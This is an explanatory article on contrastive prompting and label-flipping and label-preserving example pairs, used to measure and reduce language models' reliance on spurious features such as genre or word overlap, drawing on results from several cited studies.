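# Contrastive prompting to separate causal from spurious features in language models

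## Causal features, spurious features and paired examples

Contrastive prompting is a way to show a language model which property of an input determines the right answer. The prompt includes two examples that differ in only one property, each with its correct answer. That property matters to the task if the two answers differ, and the model can ignore it if they don't. Researchers also train and test models on such pairs, and did so before anyone used them in prompts.

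"Contrastive prompting" also refers to a different technique, in which the prompt contrasts right with wrong. Yao (2024), in *Large Language Models are Contrastive Reasoners*, asks the model for a correct and a wrong answer. Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, give the model a valid and an invalid chain of reasoning as a worked example. These prompts are meant to reduce reasoning errors and do not isolate a feature of the input.

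### Two rules that fit the same reviews

Suppose that, in a collection of film reviews, critics pan nearly every horror film and praise nearly everything else. A model that has to sort these reviews into positive and negative can use the critic's opinion, or it can use genre and answer "negative" for every horror film. The two rules give almost the same answers on this collection, so a high score cannot show which one the model has learned.

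In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) trained a linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each word, on IMDb film reviews. "Horror" was among the strongest signs of a negative review, along with "jesus", "script" and "minutes", and "romantic" was a sign of a positive review.

A *feature* is any property of the input, such as a word, the genre or the opinion. The *label* is the correct answer, here positive or negative. A *causal feature*, such as the opinion, determines the label. A *spurious feature*, such as genre, correlates with the label in the available data but doesn't determine it. A model's *reliance* on a feature is how much its answer changes when only that feature changes. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) defines spurious features in nearly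 the same way and gives the example of a date in an answer, which is spurious if the answer would be just as correct without it.

A model can learn the genre rule through *fine-tuning* or *in-context learning*. Fine-tuning is further training on labelled examples, which changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged. The prompt contains a few *demonstrations*, each an input with its answer, and the model applies the pattern to a new input. *Hard battles and easy victories in robustifying NLP models* (He, 2022) illustrates the problem with six short reviews. The three positive ones all end in an exclamation mark and the three negative ones do not, so "ends in an exclamation mark" fits all six as well as "recommends the film" does. The two rules disagree on a seventh review, "Complete waste of two hours of my time!",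 which the first labels positive and the second labels negative.

That seventh review is a small *out-of-distribution test*, a test on data that differ systematically from the training examples. For the horror case, a suitable test set would contain positive reviews of horror films and negative reviews of romances. The general name for this failure is shortcut learning, which *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes as performing well on test data that resemble the training data but failing when the data shift.

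### What each kind of pair rules out

A *contrastive pair* is designed so that the rules give different results. For example, we can edit one hostile review of a horror film in two ways.

| Review | Correct label | "Horror means negative" | "Hostile opinion means negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A horror film whose second half drags | negative | negative | negative |
| A horror film whose second half grips | positive | negative | positive |
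| A romantic comedy whose second half drags | negative | positive | negative |

The original and the gripping horror film form a *label-flipping pair*, in which the opinion and the correct label both change. This pair pushes a model towards responding to the causal feature. The original and the romantic comedy form a *label-preserving pair*, in which the genre changes but the label stays the same. This pushes the model towards ignoring the spurious feature.

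Each pair rules out the pure genre rule but leaves other rules open. Suppose a model scores a review as *s = a·o + b·g*, where *o* is +1 for a favourable opinion and −1 for a hostile one, *g* is −1 for horror and +1 for any other genre, and a score above zero means "positive". In the original collection *o* and *g* nearly always agree, so any weights with *a + b* > 0 fit. Both reviews in the label-flipping pair have *g* = −1, so classifying them correctly also requires *a* > *b*. Opinion must therefore outweigh genre, but genre can still have considerable weight. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.8, the model classifies the pair correctly but gives lukewarm praise of a horror film (*o* = 0.5) a score of 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, and so wrongly labels it negative.

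Requiring equal scores for the label-preserving pair forces *b* = 0. It does not constrain *a*, so a model that gives every review the same score also meets the requirement.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides a current example of label-preserving pairs. Demir and colleagues built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender of a person mentioned. They tagged a pair "invariant" if both prompts should get the same response, "dependent" if a correct response needs the demographic information, and "agnostic" if either treatment is acceptable. They then trained a small model (Qwen3-4B) on the invariant pairs with standard reinforcement learning, in which a reward model trained on preferences scores the answers. The answers improved overall, but the unwanted differences between the two groups grew. Every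 training batch contained both halves of its pairs, but evidently this is not enough when the training never compares the two responses. Demir and colleagues also acknowledge that their tags rest on "contestable normative claims" about when demographics should matter.

### A film title and the word "not"

Genre is an easy case because a model can ignore it without doing the task any worse. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) points out that a model can't safely ignore many of the other features in the literature on spurious correlations. Some of its examples come from natural language inference, where a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). Negation words are correlated with contradiction in the standard datasets, but a model that ignored "not" could hardly do the task.

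They separate the cases with two quantities from the theory of causation. Let a text contain feature *x* and have label *y*.

- The *probability of necessity* is the chance that the label would no longer be *y* if *x* were replaced by something else that fits the context.
- The *probability of sufficiency* starts from a text that lacks *x* and has some other label, and is the chance that putting *x* in would produce *y*.

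Necessity and sufficiency are both averages over contexts. Replacing the title in "Titanic is great" doesn't change the sentiment, and neither does adding the title to another review, so its necessity and sufficiency are both about zero. The title is *irrelevant*, though it can still correlate with praise because famous films tend to get good reviews. Negation has high necessity, because "I love dogs" contradicts "I don't love dogs" and removing the negation removes the contradiction. But in an example from He's talk, "I love dogs" and "I don't love cats" are neutral despite the negation, so negation is *necessary but not sufficient*.

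Joshi and colleagues call both the title and "not" spurious, because they define spuriousness as one minus the probability of sufficiency. They admit that this may be too strict for language, where context can modify the effect of almost any word. Under the narrower definition above, only the title is spurious, and "not" is part of a causal feature that also includes the words it negates. Under either definition, a model should ignore the title and respond to "not" in combination with the words it negates.

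Changing a title gives a label-preserving pair, but changing "not" usually changes the correct answer, so a test for overreliance on "not" has to keep the word and alter the text around it, which introduces other features. Joshi and colleagues show how large that side effect can be, using word overlap between premise and hypothesis, a feature that correlates with entailment and, like "not", is necessary but not sufficient. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, on the MNLI dataset and tested it on high-overlap pairs where the correct answer was *not* entailment. Accuracy was 93.6% on such pairs from MNLI but 56.2% on those from HANS, a challenge set that other researchers built to catch models that treat high overlap as entailment. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, so some of the shortfall may come from unfamiliar grammar.

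They also examined debiasing methods, which weaken the link between a spurious feature and the label or erase the feature from the model's internal representation. For comparison, they added an irrelevant feature to MNLI, a double exclamation mark that appeared with the neutral label 90% of the time. Erasing this feature from the representation barely affected accuracy on the task. Accuracy fell sharply on examples where the overlap rule fails when they erased word overlap, because this also removed combinations of features that the model needed.

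Milder debiasing left word overlap encoded in the model's representations. A probe, a small classifier trained to predict a feature from those representations, detected overlap with 90.5% accuracy before debiasing. After Joshi and colleagues balanced the training data so that overlap no longer predicted the label, accuracy was 91.5%. Two methods that reweight the examples gave 91.3% and 88.3%. A feature can stay encoded in a model that no longer misuses it. A model that correctly represents "not good", for example, has to represent "not" somewhere, and a probe will find it.

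Joshi and colleagues conclude that debiasing does make the irrelevant exclamation marks harder to extract, but their results clearly support this for only one method, balancing the data. They measured how compactly a probe can recover the feature, with higher scores meaning easier recovery. Balancing the data cut the score from 47.6 to 10.2, while the reweighting methods left it at 42.9 and 48.5. The probe still detected the marks at least 97.7% of the time in every case.

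### Why counting cannot find the spurious features

Someone has to decide that genre is spurious and opinion is not, though it would be convenient to determine this from the data. Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2021 that in a language understanding task, every simple correlation between the label and an input feature, such as a single word, is spurious, because context can always reverse the word's contribution. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) tests this proposal on a toy grammar small enough to work through by hand.

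Each sentence has three slots: a food, a linking verb that may be negated, and an adjective phrase, as in "The pizza was not too greasy." By construction, the sentiment depends only on the verb and the adjective phrase. Eisenstein makes pizza more common in positive sentences and sushi more common in negative ones by giving the combinations pizza-positive and sushi-negative a probability of (1 + α)/4 each, and the two opposite combinations (1 − α)/4 each. At α = 0.6, 80% of the pizza sentences are positive. Yet swapping pizza for sushi never changes a sentence's sentiment, so the food correlates with sentiment without affecting it, as in the horror case.

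The grammar can also produce causal features that don't correlate with sentiment. If half the positive sentences and half the negative ones use a negated verb, positive sentences read "was delicious" or "wasn't disappointing", and negative ones read "was disappointing" or "wasn't delicious". "Delicious" then appears equally often under both labels, and so does "wasn't". Changing either the verb or the adjective flips the sentiment, but neither correlates with it on its own.

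So correlation with the label is neither necessary nor sufficient for a causal effect. Eisenstein concludes that individual features will correlate with labels except in very rare circumstances, and that identifying the dangerous correlations requires knowledge of the task. "Horror" and "tedious" may look similar in a table of word counts, but a person can tell them apart by knowing what a review is for.

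Counting how often a pattern occurs with a label also gives little evidence about whether a particular model relies on that pattern. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched MNLI for surface patterns that go with a label, had a language model edit each pattern out of real examples while keeping the correct label, and measured how far a classifier's prediction moved. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, had an odds ratio of 10.01, meaning the odds of its associated label were about ten times as high when it was present. The test found no reliance on this pattern in either of the two classifiers they tried, BERT and RoBERTa. It also found no reliance on individual sentiment words in two sets of reviews, where the average odds ratios were around 5. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected the sentiment result, since those words correlate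 with the label by expressing what the task measures. However, the sentiment check used a single training run of BERT, and both classifiers are much older and smaller than the models people prompt today.

### Where the pairs came from

Kaushik and colleagues used human knowledge directly by paying crowd workers to revise IMDb reviews under three instructions: make the opposite label true, keep the text coherent, and change nothing unnecessary. In a review that gave a sports film 3 stars out of 10 and called a scene in it one of the "worst ever", a worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and the 3 to an 8. Other workers did the same for inference items from the SNLI dataset, rewriting either the premise or the hypothesis so that a different label applied. Each original and its revision form a label-flipping pair.

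The classifiers did badly on whichever half they were not trained on. The figures below are the percentages of reviews that a linear classifier and BERT classified correctly.

| Training reviews | Linear, originals | Linear, edits | BERT, originals | BERT, edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 edits | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both (3,400) | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

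The linear classifier scored about 50% on the edited reviews, roughly what guessing would achieve. With a larger training set of 3,400 original reviews, it still reached only 54.3%. BERT did far better on the edited reviews, and Kaushik and colleagues suspect that its much larger pretraining corpus contained text in which the spurious patterns did not hold. On natural language inference, however, BERT fine-tuned on 500,000 original SNLI pairs scored 90.4% on original test items and 54.3% on items with an edited premise.

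The word "horror" shows how the combined training set works. Editors who rewrote a negative review as a positive one had no reason to change the film's genre, so each negative horror review gained a positive counterpart. In the edited set alone, horror reviews are therefore mostly positive, and a classifier can learn that association as easily as the original negative one. The two associations cancel when the sets are combined.

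BERT could tell original reviews from edited ones 77.3% of the time, so the pairs differed in a little more than the opinion. Kaushik and colleagues also reported gains on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp text in almost every comparison, and later work on generalisation has re-examined that claim.

Each edited review cost 65 cents and took a worker about five minutes. Language models can now do the editing. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Jaimes, 2025) gives a model a premise, a hypothesis and a target label, and tells it to change the premise as little as possible and leave the hypothesis alone.

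## Measuring which feature a model relies on

To stop a model from relying on a shortcut, a prompt writer has to know which feature the model currently uses. Pairs that vary genre, for example, don't help a model that already ignores genre. The usual way to identify the feature is to give the model inputs on which two rules disagree and see which rule its answers follow, because neither a high score on the horror collection nor a probe of the model's internal representations would reveal which feature it uses.

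### Sixteen demonstrations that fit two rules

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) measures which feature GPT-3 relies on. In the paper's opening example, every review labelled 1 praises a film and every review labelled 0 complains about a restaurant, so the labels could stand for sentiment or for topic. The model then has to label "The steak is incredible, and is reasonably priced," which is 1 if it follows sentiment and 0 if it follows topic.

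The full test has four steps.

1. Take a dataset's own label as the default feature, *h₁*, and pick a rival feature, *h₂*. Both have the value 0 or 1.
2. Draw 16 demonstrations on which *h₁* and *h₂* agree, eight labelled 0 and eight labelled 1, and shuffle them. The labels are bare digits, so they give no hint of what they mean.
3. Ask the model to label 1,200 new items on which *h₁* and *h₂* disagree, balanced between the two possible combinations.
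4. Count how often the model's answer *f(x)* matches each rule, and average over three separate draws of demonstrations.

The score for a rule *h* is its *h-accuracy*, the share of test items with *f(x)* = *h(x)*. With two labels and two rules that always disagree, the two scores add up to 100%, so a score of 90% for sentiment shows a clear preference. A score near 50% is ambiguous because a model that guesses, or gives every item the same label, also gets 50%.

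In January 2023, Si and colleagues ran the test on davinci, the original GPT-3 model, and text-davinci-002, a version that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. The tasks were to classify sentiment in IMDb and Yelp reviews, toxicity in online comments (CivilComments) and entailment in MNLI, and to answer yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ). The rival features included length, capital letters, word overlap, the source of a text and the demographic group a comment mentions. The table gives the percentage of test items on which each model followed the default feature, averaged over the rival features.

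| Default feature | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | 89.3 | 97.3 |
| Entailment | 31.9 | 66.1 |
| Answer to a yes/no question | 38.2 | 73.4 |
| Toxicity of a comment | 45.8 | 45.9 |

Both models strongly preferred sentiment to the alternatives. When the alternative was the exclamation-mark rule from He's six reviews, davinci followed sentiment 98.3% of the time and text-davinci-002 99.1%. The models differed on entailment. When the demonstrations fitted both entailment and the genre of the text (government documents versus fiction or telephone calls), davinci followed genre on 88.5% of the test items, while text-davinci-002 followed entailment on 65.9%. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction training may have exposed text-davinci-002 to similar tasks.

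Two closely related models can learn different rules from the same 16 examples, so a preference measured on one model poorly predicts another's.

### What changed the preference and what did not

Si and colleagues then tried to steer each model towards a chosen feature, which was sometimes the default and sometimes the rival. They tested four changes to the prompt, one at a time:

- *Label words* that name the feature, such as "movie" in place of 1.
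- An *instruction* that describes the feature and asks the model to use it.
- An *explanation* after each demonstration, such as "The review ends with an exclamation mark. Therefore, the answer is 1". The model then writes its own explanation before it answers.
- *Counterexamples*, here demonstrations in which the unintended feature points to the wrong answer, in place of half of the original 16.

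The table gives the average percentage of answers that followed the intended feature, first without help and then with each change. The two columns for the default feature leave out sentiment, where there was almost no room for improvement.

| Change to the prompt | davinci, towards default | text-davinci-002, towards default | davinci, towards rival | text-davinci-002, towards rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
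| None | 39.5 | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| Label words | 51.4 | 66.2 | 62.5 | 54.9 |
| Instruction | 41.1 | 71.3 | 44.5 | 54.7 |
| Explanations | 53.9 | 66.0 | 61.2 | 64.3 |
| Counterexamples | 52.4 | 68.5 | 65.5 | 51.6 |

Instructions had almost no effect on davinci, which is unsurprising for a model without instruction training. More surprisingly, counterexamples were not consistently the most effective change, even though only they contradict the wrong rule. Label words and explanations sometimes worked better, although the demonstrations still fitted both rules. Si and colleagues take this as a sign that in-context learning works partly by recognising a familiar task, and that models may not use all the information in their demonstrations.

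There are large differences between features that the averages don't show. These are the percentages of text-davinci-002's answers that followed the rival feature when it was the intended one.

| Intended feature | No help | Label words | Instruction | Explanations | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of a review (IMDb or Yelp) | 7.6 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 73.6 | 99.3 |
| Length of a review | 1.4 | 72.3 | 18.9 | 57.4 | 23.9 |
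| Final punctuation of a review | 0.9 | 3.4 | about 15 | 49.5 | 2.0 |
| Genre in MNLI | 34.1 | 96.6 | 75.8 | 83.9 | 75.7 |
| Word overlap in MNLI | 39.2 | 36.1 | 35.4 | 42.3 | 51.9 |

A single instruction turned a strong preference for sentiment into an almost complete preference for source, but the model's use of punctuation hardly changed. When eight of the 16 demonstrations contradicted the sentiment rule, the model still followed sentiment on 98% of the test items. Even the 49.5% reached with explanations is no better than guessing. Si and colleagues found that it was generally hard to make models use features unrelated to meaning, such as length and overlap, and they suspect that models have trouble recognising overlap at all. If so, some of these failures come from an inability to recognise the feature rather than a strong preference for another, and the test cannot separate the two.

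The same caution applies to davinci's 12.9-point gain from counterexamples in favour of the default feature, which raised its average from 39.5% to 52.4%, about chance. Across 13 rival features or groups of features, all but one of the scores with counterexamples fell between 48% and 56%. In the genre test, davinci followed entailment 11.5% of the time without counterexamples and 53.4% with them. The counterexamples most likely stopped davinci from relying on genre without getting it to judge entailment. text-davinci-002 reached 79.2% on the same comparison, so it had probably learned the task. Anyone who repeats the test should therefore check that the model can apply the intended feature when no other feature competes with it.

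Both GPT-3 versions are out of date, and nobody seems to have repeated the test directly on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest study, *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025), tested GPT-4, a 2023 model, on Boolean functions instead of text. These functions turn a row of true/false inputs into one true/false output. When the examples fitted both a simple and a complex function, GPT-4 applied the simple one to new inputs, and it applied the complex one when only that function fitted. The same behaviour on text would be a problem, because "ends in an exclamation mark" is a simpler rule than "recommends the film". But GPT-3 used sentiment rather than punctuation almost every time, so for ordinary text the tasks a model has already learned probably matter more than simplicity.

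The results for instructions may be the most outdated. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) compared how much models gain from a task description with how much an ideal statistical learner would gain. Pretrained language models underused very specific descriptions when they answered directly, and most came close to the ideal only with reasoning. The experiments did not involve spurious features, but a repeat of the ambiguous-prompt test on current models should run each prompt with and without reasoning.

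### From a list of suspects to a confirmed shortcut

Si and colleagues had to think of every rival feature themselves. Ravuru and Srivastava's method, UNMASK, automates that step for classifiers trained on a labelled dataset. It first prompts GPT-4o to find surface patterns in batches of MNLI examples with the labels hidden. For each pattern, GPT-4o also writes a line of code that returns true or false for any example. One such line checks whether the hypothesis has more than 1.5 times as many words as the premise. GPT-4o produced 625 candidates, and removing duplicates and faulty code left 172.

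Ravuru and Srivastava then ran the expressions on 5,000 training examples and kept a pattern only if it appeared with one of the labels more often than chance would explain, both in the main part of the sample and in a held-out 30%. They ranked the remaining patterns by the strength of the association, how common the pattern was and how well it predicted the label, and took the top ten.

Up to this point the method has described the dataset. To find out about the model, Ravuru and Srivastava first looked at examples that contain a pattern but have a different correct label from the one it suggests. All ten patterns passed this check for BERT and for RoBERTa, the two classifiers they tested: each model predicted the suggested label more often when the pattern was present than when it was absent. Some other property that accompanies the pattern could produce the same result, however, so the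 last step edits the text. GPT-4o rewrites an example to remove the pattern and keep the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, labels the new text without knowing which label it should have. For each accepted edit, the measurement is

Δ*p* = *p*(*y* | edited text) − *p*(*y* | original text),

where *y* is the label that goes with the pattern and *p* is the probability the classifier gives it. The model counts as using the pattern if the average Δ*p* is a fall of more than 3 percentage points and is statistically significant at the 1% level.

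BERT passed for nine patterns and RoBERTa for six. The table lists changes in percentage points. These appear to be BERT's, since RoBERTa's changes were below 3 points for the patterns marked "BERT only".

| Pattern | Label it goes with | Average Δ*p* | Edited examples | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | entailment | −15.0 | 106 | both |
| More than half of the words in common | entailment | −13.2 | 188 | both |
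| Shared words over 40% of all distinct words | entailment | −11.4 | 141 | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | −11.1 | 93 | both |
| "Never", "nothing" or similar in one sentence only | contradiction | −8.6 | 152 | both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | contradiction | −7.9 | 421 | both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | contradiction | −10.1 | 47 | BERT only |
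| "There", "is" or similar in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | −6.8 | 78 | BERT only |
| "And" or "but" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | contradiction | −6.7 | 75 | BERT only |
| "Always" or "every" in premise, "never" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | −7.4 | 27 | neither |

The last row is the pattern with the odds ratio of 10.01. It seems safer to describe BERT's reliance on this pattern as unconfirmed than as absent. BERT's average fall was 7.4 points, almost the same as for negation words, but the test had only 27 edited examples for this pattern, compared with 421 for negation words. Ravuru and Srivastava put the chance of detecting an effect of the observed size at about one in three, though they still think non-use is the better explanation.

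The confirmed effects may also be overestimates. The edits often removed co-occurring patterns together, so each figure is an upper bound on what one pattern contributes, and the three overlap patterns are clearly versions of a single shortcut. Some edits may also have changed the correct label. A human reviewer checked 50 of the MNLI edits and judged that 45 had kept the label, while the other five were borderline cases, such as changing "never" to "rarely". If one edit in ten weakened a contradiction, and BERT correctly lowered the probability of contradiction by 80 points each time, the average would fall by 8 points without any shortcut, which is as large as the effect for negation. This explanation is less likely because RoBERTa's predictions barely changed for three of the patterns under the same edits, and the overlap effects are larger than 8 points.

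Confirming that a model uses a feature does not show that the feature is spurious. On CivilComments, the method confirmed ten patterns. Removing derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points, but many people would consider insults part of what makes a comment toxic. The method also cannot detect features that a line of code cannot express, such as tone or topic, and opinion and genre would be hard to express that way.

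### Two measures of reliance

BERT and RoBERTa give a probability for every label, so Δ*p* is easy to compute. With a prompted model, often only the answer is available, so two simpler measures are useful.

The *flip rate* is the share of answers that change when only the spurious feature changes. Take *n* label-preserving pairs, in which *xᵢ′* is *xᵢ* with the spurious feature altered:

flip rate = (number of pairs with *f*(*xᵢ*) ≠ *f*(*xᵢ′*)) / *n*.

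The flip rate, the share of answers that change when the feature is edited, is zero for a model that ignores the feature. It is also zero for a model that gives every input the same answer, so it needs to be reported with accuracy. The flip rate misses changes in probability that leave the answer the same, such as a drop in the probability of "positive" from 95% to 60%. If the model samples its answers at random, some will change between two runs on identical text. Running the unedited inputs twice gives a baseline rate for comparison.

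The *accuracy gap* needs no edited text. It sorts ordinary test items by whether the spurious feature points to the right answer:

accuracy gap = accuracy where the feature points to the right answer − accuracy where it points to the wrong one.

The second group contains the counterexamples, such as praised horror films. The weakness of this measure is that the groups can differ in other ways, as with the unfamiliar grammar in HANS, so part of a gap may come from those differences rather than the feature.

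On a two-label task, the flip rate and the accuracy gap are closely related. Suppose every test item comes in two versions, with the spurious feature pointing to the right answer in the first and the wrong answer in the second. Let *u* be the share of items the model gets right only in the first version, and *v* the share it gets right only in the second. The flip rate is *u* + *v* and the accuracy gap is *u* − *v*. With *u* = 12% and *v* = 4%, 16% of the answers flip but the gap is only 8 points. The gap can therefore be small even when many answers flip, if the feature moves some answers toward the label it points to and others away from it.

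### Why average accuracy misleads

Take a test set of 1,000 items in which 10% are counterexamples. A change to the prompt moves accuracy from 90% to 86% on the 900 ordinary items, and from 50% to 80% on the 100 counterexamples. The averages are

- before: 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 50 = 86%
- after: 0.9 × 86 + 0.1 × 80 = 85.4%.

The model answered 30 more counterexamples correctly but 36 fewer ordinary items, so its average accuracy fell by 0.6 points. The accuracy gap between the two groups shrank from 40 points to 6. Someone who looked only at average accuracy would reject the change, even though it removed most of the gap.

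The average can also mislead in the other direction. If the two accuracies had moved to 92% and 35%, the average would have risen to 86.3% while the gap widened to 57 points. If a share *q* of the items are counterexamples, the average changes by (1 − *q*) times the change on ordinary items plus *q* times the change on counterexamples. With the original figures this is −4(1 − *q*) + 30*q*, which is positive once *q* exceeds about 12%. On a test set with equal numbers of both kinds, the same change to the prompt would have raised the average from 70% to 83%. Whether the average rises or falls therefore depends on how common counterexamples are in the test data, and the data from which a model learned a shortcut usually contain few of them.

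Ravuru and Srivastava report that BERT trained on MNLI in the usual way scored roughly 84% on MNLI's test items. On HANS, its accuracy was above 97% on items where high word overlap pointed to the correct answer, but between 1.4% and 9.5% on the three types of item where overlap pointed to the wrong one. They also retrained BERT's final layer on balanced groups of examples from CivilComments. Average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%, but accuracy on the worst of 16 groups, defined by toxicity and the identity mentioned, rose from 59.0% to 71.8%.

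The gap in accuracy between the counterexamples and the other examples should not be reported alone, because a model that drops to 50% on both groups has no gap. Reporting each group's accuracy shows whether the gap closed because accuracy rose on the counterexamples or fell on the other examples.

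## Writing pairs that differ in one feature

Once a test shows that a model relies on genre, someone has to write the pairs. The five steps for doing this build on the instructions Kaushik and colleagues gave their crowd workers and the checks they ran afterwards.

1. Choose the feature to change: the causal feature for a label-flipping pair, the spurious feature for a label-preserving pair.
2. Change as few words as possible.
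3. Keep the text coherent. A review that calls a film gripping and then complains of boredom has no clear label.
4. Ask someone who did not write the edit to label the new text, without telling them the intended label.
5. Look for anything else that changed, both within each pair and across the whole set.

Here are four edits of a short negative review, "A horror film without a single scare."

| Pair | Edited review | Intended label | Result |
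|---|---|---|---|
| Label-flipping, good | A horror film with a scare in every scene. | positive | Only the opinion changes. |
| Label-flipping, faulty | A romantic comedy with a laugh in every scene. | positive | Genre changes too, so "horror means negative" fits both reviews. |
| Label-preserving, good | A romantic comedy without a single laugh. | negative | The genre changes and the complaint stays. |
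| Label-preserving, faulty | A romantic comedy without a single scare. | negative | The complaint disappears, because nobody expects scares from a romantic comedy. |

The smallest edit is not always the right one. The faulty label-preserving edit changes fewer words than the good one, because keeping the opinion fixed requires a second change, from "scare" to "laugh".

There is usually more than one way to reverse a review's sentiment. Kaushik and colleagues gave each review to two workers, who agreed on only 25.5% of the positions that either of them edited. Agreement was 41.6% on the shortest reviews and 16.2% on the longest. Some workers replaced adjectives or changed the star rating. Others turned a fact into a hope, so that a fantasy world "is supposed to be fantastic", or made praise sarcastic by putting "realistic" in quotation marks.

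The fourth step matters more than the low rejection rates suggest. Kaushik and colleagues read the edited reviews themselves and rejected about 2%. For the inference items, they asked three other workers whether the proposed label was right, and discarded about 9% of the data. But when Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022, *DISCO*) had new annotators choose labels for a sample of these human edits, the majority chose the intended label only 82.6% of the time. The annotators and the sample were different, but people are probably more likely to accept a doubtful label when shown it than to choose it themselves.

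A simple check for the fifth step is to train a classifier to tell originals from edits. BERT's 77.3% accuracy on the reviews shows that edited reviews differ detectably from originals. On the inference items it scored 64.8% and 69.7%, about the same as always guessing the larger class (66.7%). Knowing whether a review was edited does not by itself reveal its label, because half the originals and half the edits are positive. But a model could combine this with genre and learn that horror means negative in an original review and positive in an edited one. Comparing length and punctuation between the positive and negative texts can also help show whether the editors introduced a new spurious feature.

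### Why flipping the label cancels genre

Suppose a collection contains 200 horror reviews, of which 180 are negative, and an editor writes a label-flipping edit of every one.

| Horror reviews | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 180 | 20 |
| Edits | 20 | 180 |
| Total | 200 | 200 |

Before the edits, 90% of the reviews containing "horror" were labeled negative; afterwards, the word no longer predicted the label. Adding 200 ordinary horror reviews instead would have left the share at 90%, with about 360 negative reviews and 40 positive.

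The same happens to every feature the editors leave alone, including those nobody has noticed. *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a director's name, "Nolan", that appears mostly in positive reviews.

The balance depends on editing every review. Editing a random 100 of the 200 horror reviews gives an expected 190 negative and 110 positive reviews, counting both originals and edits, so 63% are still negative. Kaushik and colleagues found a similar dilution. Their linear classifier scored 87.3% on edited reviews after training on equal numbers of originals and edits, but 76.2% after training on 19,000 originals and 1,700 edits. BERT's score fell much less, from 95.1% to 93.9%.

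Label-flipping pairs can make a causal feature look spurious. Suppose 60 of the negative horror reviews complain about a slow first hour, and none of the positive ones do. An editor can flip "a slow first hour, and it never recovers" by changing the ending to "but it recovers brilliantly". If the editor does this every time, "slow" appears in 60 negative and 60 positive reviews and looks as useless as "horror", although a slow first hour is a real complaint. The edited words predict the label perfectly, so a model trained on these pairs can learn to look for the phrases that editors tend to change and ignore the other reasons a critic might give. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) tests for this problem, and *PairCFR* (2024) proposes a training method to reduce it.

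One precaution is to have several editors change different parts of the same review. Kaushik and colleagues had two edits of most reviews but kept only one per review, chosen at random.

Another option is to add label-preserving pairs. Suppose the collection also contains 200 reviews of romances, of which 20 are negative. If an editor adds a copy of each review with the genre switched between horror and romance but the opinions unchanged, each genre has 400 reviews, 200 of them negative. Genre no longer predicts the label, and "slow" still goes with negative reviews. However, these pairs only remove the correlation with genre, while label-flipping pairs also deal with features the editor never thought of. The two kinds of pair therefore compensate for each other's weaknesses, and the same trade-off arises when the texts are answers for a reward model to score.

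### Pairs written by language models

The early evidence on machine-written edits comes from models that are now outdated. Li and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 guidelines, a demonstration and a labelled example, and asked it to find and replace the words that determine the label. They then fine-tuned the small models BERT and BART on 5 to 50 examples per label, with and without the edits.

The edits raised accuracy by about 11 points on sentiment but lowered the score by about 4 points on TACRED, a dataset in which the model must name the relation between two people or things in a sentence. GPT-3.5 itself had about 93% accuracy on the sentiment task but an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of only 22% on TACRED, so it isn't surprising that it wrote bad edits for TACRED. Some of the gain on sentiment may also come from having more training text, since the original training sets were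 tiny.

Li and colleagues read 100 of the edits for relation tasks and found that most of the unreasonable ones had the two entities in the wrong order or attached the relation to the wrong entity. In one, GPT-3.5 made a good edit, changing a flight that "departs from" an airport to one that "arrives at" it, but gave the relation backwards. GPT-3.5 also chose certain relations as targets more often than others, which unbalanced the labels.

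They also compared Llama-2's base models with its chat models, which are further trained to follow instructions. BERT averaged 60.2% on sentiment without edits, between 56.9% and 60.7% with edits from the base models, and between 68.7% and 72.0% with edits from the chat models. Increasing the model's size tenfold made much less difference than the chat training. Having GPT-3.5 explain its edit step by step did not reliably help, because it sometimes named the right replacement and then wrote a sentence that made a different change.

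DISCO relies on writing too many edits and discarding the bad ones. Chen and colleagues split the premise of an inference item into phrases, blanked out one phrase at a time, and had GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) fill the blank so that a new label would apply. Simple rules then removed text copied from the prompt, edits that used negation words to flip the label, and premises that shared too many words with the hypothesis. Finally, a larger classifier trained for the task (DeBERTa) scored each remaining edit by

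Δ = *p*(new label | edited premise, hypothesis) − *p*(new label | original premise, hypothesis),

and the method kept edits with a large increase.

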